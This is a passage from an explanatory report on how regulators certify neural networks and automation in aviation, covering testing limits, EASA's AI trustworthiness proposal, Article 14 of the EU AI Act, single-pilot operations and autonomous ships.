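Checking which code the tests have run no longer helps either. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications on every picture, so testing it on a single image can run nearly every line of code, whether or not the network can recognise a runway at night.

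The last difficulty is choosing the tests, because nobody knows in advance where a network's behaviour changes. Testers of the altitude alert know that its behaviour should change at 300 feet, so they test above and below that height. The taxiing network mistook a side marking for the centreline on a clear morning but not at night, and its designers had no reason to test for that difference.

Mathematical proof can partly solve this problem for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, such as giving no alert when the other aircraft was far enough away. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons. Its five inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state exactly what it should do. Proving that a network recognises every runway would first require a mathematical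 definition of what a runway looks like in a photograph.

### Why flight testing cannot fill the gap

Replacing the chain with test flights would take too long. By the same arithmetic as for test miles on the road, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once per billion hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

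A test programme of 5,000 hours without a failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one per 1,700 hours. The ATSB had a service history of 128 million hours for the type of data unit on Qantas flight 72. Even with no failures in that time, the upper limit would be about one per 43 million hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that tests cannot show that ordinary software is as reliable as the rule requires, and the same is true of a neural network. For ordinary software, evidence from the development process makes up for this, but that evidence is weaker for a network. ASTM F3269 allows a manufacturer to surround the network with verified monitors and a simple fallback instead, so that only those parts need the usual evidence.

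### EASA's proposal for AI

On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The conference paper by EASA describes the four levels that the agency uses to sort AI by its relationship with the human:

- At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- At Level 1, it helps a person to analyse information or decide, for example by suggesting an airport for a diversion.
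- At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

According to its rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA based this work on its earlier guidance for Levels 1 and 2. Level 2 is the hardest for the pilot, who has to judge actions that are already under way. At Level 1 a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion, and at Level 3 nobody relies on a pilot to catch a mistake as it happens.

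EASA intends AI assurance to replace the broken links. Manufacturers would have to state the conditions the system is for, show that the training data represent those conditions, test how the system performs on new data and under disturbances, and keep monitoring it in service. Reviewers could then scrutinize the data much as they now scrutinize written requirements, but this would not make the data complete. If nobody photographed an unusual runway, the network could not learn from it and a reviewer could not see from the data that it was missing.

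EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants regulators to ask whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how alerts, training, override and recovery will work. This is a better test than asking whether the human has an off switch, because having a brake pedal was not enough for the driver in San Antonio.

EASA's guidance distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for pilots. Engineers and investigators need enough detail to find out why a system behaved as it did, and they can spend days on it. Pilots need a short, relevant explanation in time to use it. EASA sensibly wants the amount of explanation to suit the situation, but a regulator would also need to test whether the explanation is faithful, as researchers have done for driving models.

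### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The proposal is also EASA's response to the EU's general law on AI. Article 14 of that law requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (which the Article names), interpret the system's output correctly, and override or stop it.

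Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Under Article 108, the EU must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes its aviation rules, so EASA can adapt them. It will need to, because stopping a program is safe when it is sorting job applications but not when it is landing an aircraft. Making operators aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since explaining it to Skitka's students did not help them catch silent failures.

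### Where the AI rules stand

The specifications in NPA 2025-07 are not yet binding. EASA still described them as a proposal in its September 2026 paper. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that they form a general framework, which a second proposal would connect to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, but the September paper does not list it among the agency's recent publications. A delay would not be surprising, because the rulemaking plan lists 17 sets of rules that may need changes, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

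In June 2026, EASA (2026) went further and published draft guidance for Level 3, where the human may be in another place or absent altogether. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Consultation closed on 12 August. European aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average. About two-thirds rejected at least one use, and many worried about losing their own skills.

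In 2025, the industry standards body SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, were still drafting a process standard to accompany such rules. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It concentrates on systems that finish learning before they enter service, so the assessor can at least examine a system that no longer changes through learning.

The FAA set out its planned approach to AI in a 2024 roadmap, which does not set rules. The agency plans to start with low-risk uses, build on industry standards, and treat systems that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn in operation. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and use it remain responsible.

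### Flying with fewer pilots

Airliners carry at least two pilots, and on long flights one or two more so they can take turns resting. Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault have worked on extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board.

Manufacturers argue that cruise is quiet and that automation can cover the rare emergency. Airliners once carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and accident rates fell as these jobs disappeared. An Airbus A350 can make an emergency descent by itself if the cabin loses pressure and the pilots do not respond. Since 2020, some small aircraft have had an approved system that chooses an airport and lands if the pilot collapses. A pilot who has slept properly during cruise may also land better than one who has stayed at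 the controls throughout. Airlines would save money, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to argue for this.

Pilots' unions, which have jobs to protect, reply that the second pilot is a safety system in constant use. That pilot catches mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and takes over if the other falls ill. A pilot asleep in a bunk can't do any of this immediately, and people are slow and confused for some minutes after waking.

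In June 2025 EASA concluded a study of both ideas by a group under the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers found that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew flying in current cockpits was as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, called this "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns but accepted that it was not a final verdict.

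A second person did not help in Skitka's experiment, which weakens the unions' argument about monitoring. But the experiment did not test what happens when one person can no longer work. Aviation doctors commonly allow an airline pilot to keep flying in a two-pilot crew if the pilot's risk of sudden incapacity is no more than 1% a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about one case per million hours. If each case destroyed a single-pilot aircraft, the rate of such losses would be about 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic system failure. An automatic landing system would have to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 such emergencies to bring the rate below that limit.

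With a second pilot resting on board, the figures are less alarming, because the aircraft needs to fly unattended for only a few minutes. The manufacturer would still have to reassess every failure it had relied on the crew to handle. A lone pilot may be overloaded by work that is reasonable for two, or may doze off and not be woken by an alert that a busy pilot would reliably notice.

### Ships

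The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has developed a code for autonomous cargo ships. It planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Its members agreed during the drafting that a human master must be responsible for every such ship, however automated, but that the master may work ashore and, in some conditions, be responsible for several ships at once. Remote operators would supervise the ships from a control centre and intervene when necessary. They would usually have more time to respond than a driver or a pilot. The *Royal Majesty*, for example, drifted off course for more than a day before it ran aground. But remote operators would depend entirely on the data the ship sent them. An operator watching the *Royal Majesty*'s map from ashore would have been misled just as its officers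 were, unless the control centre also received data from an independent instrument.
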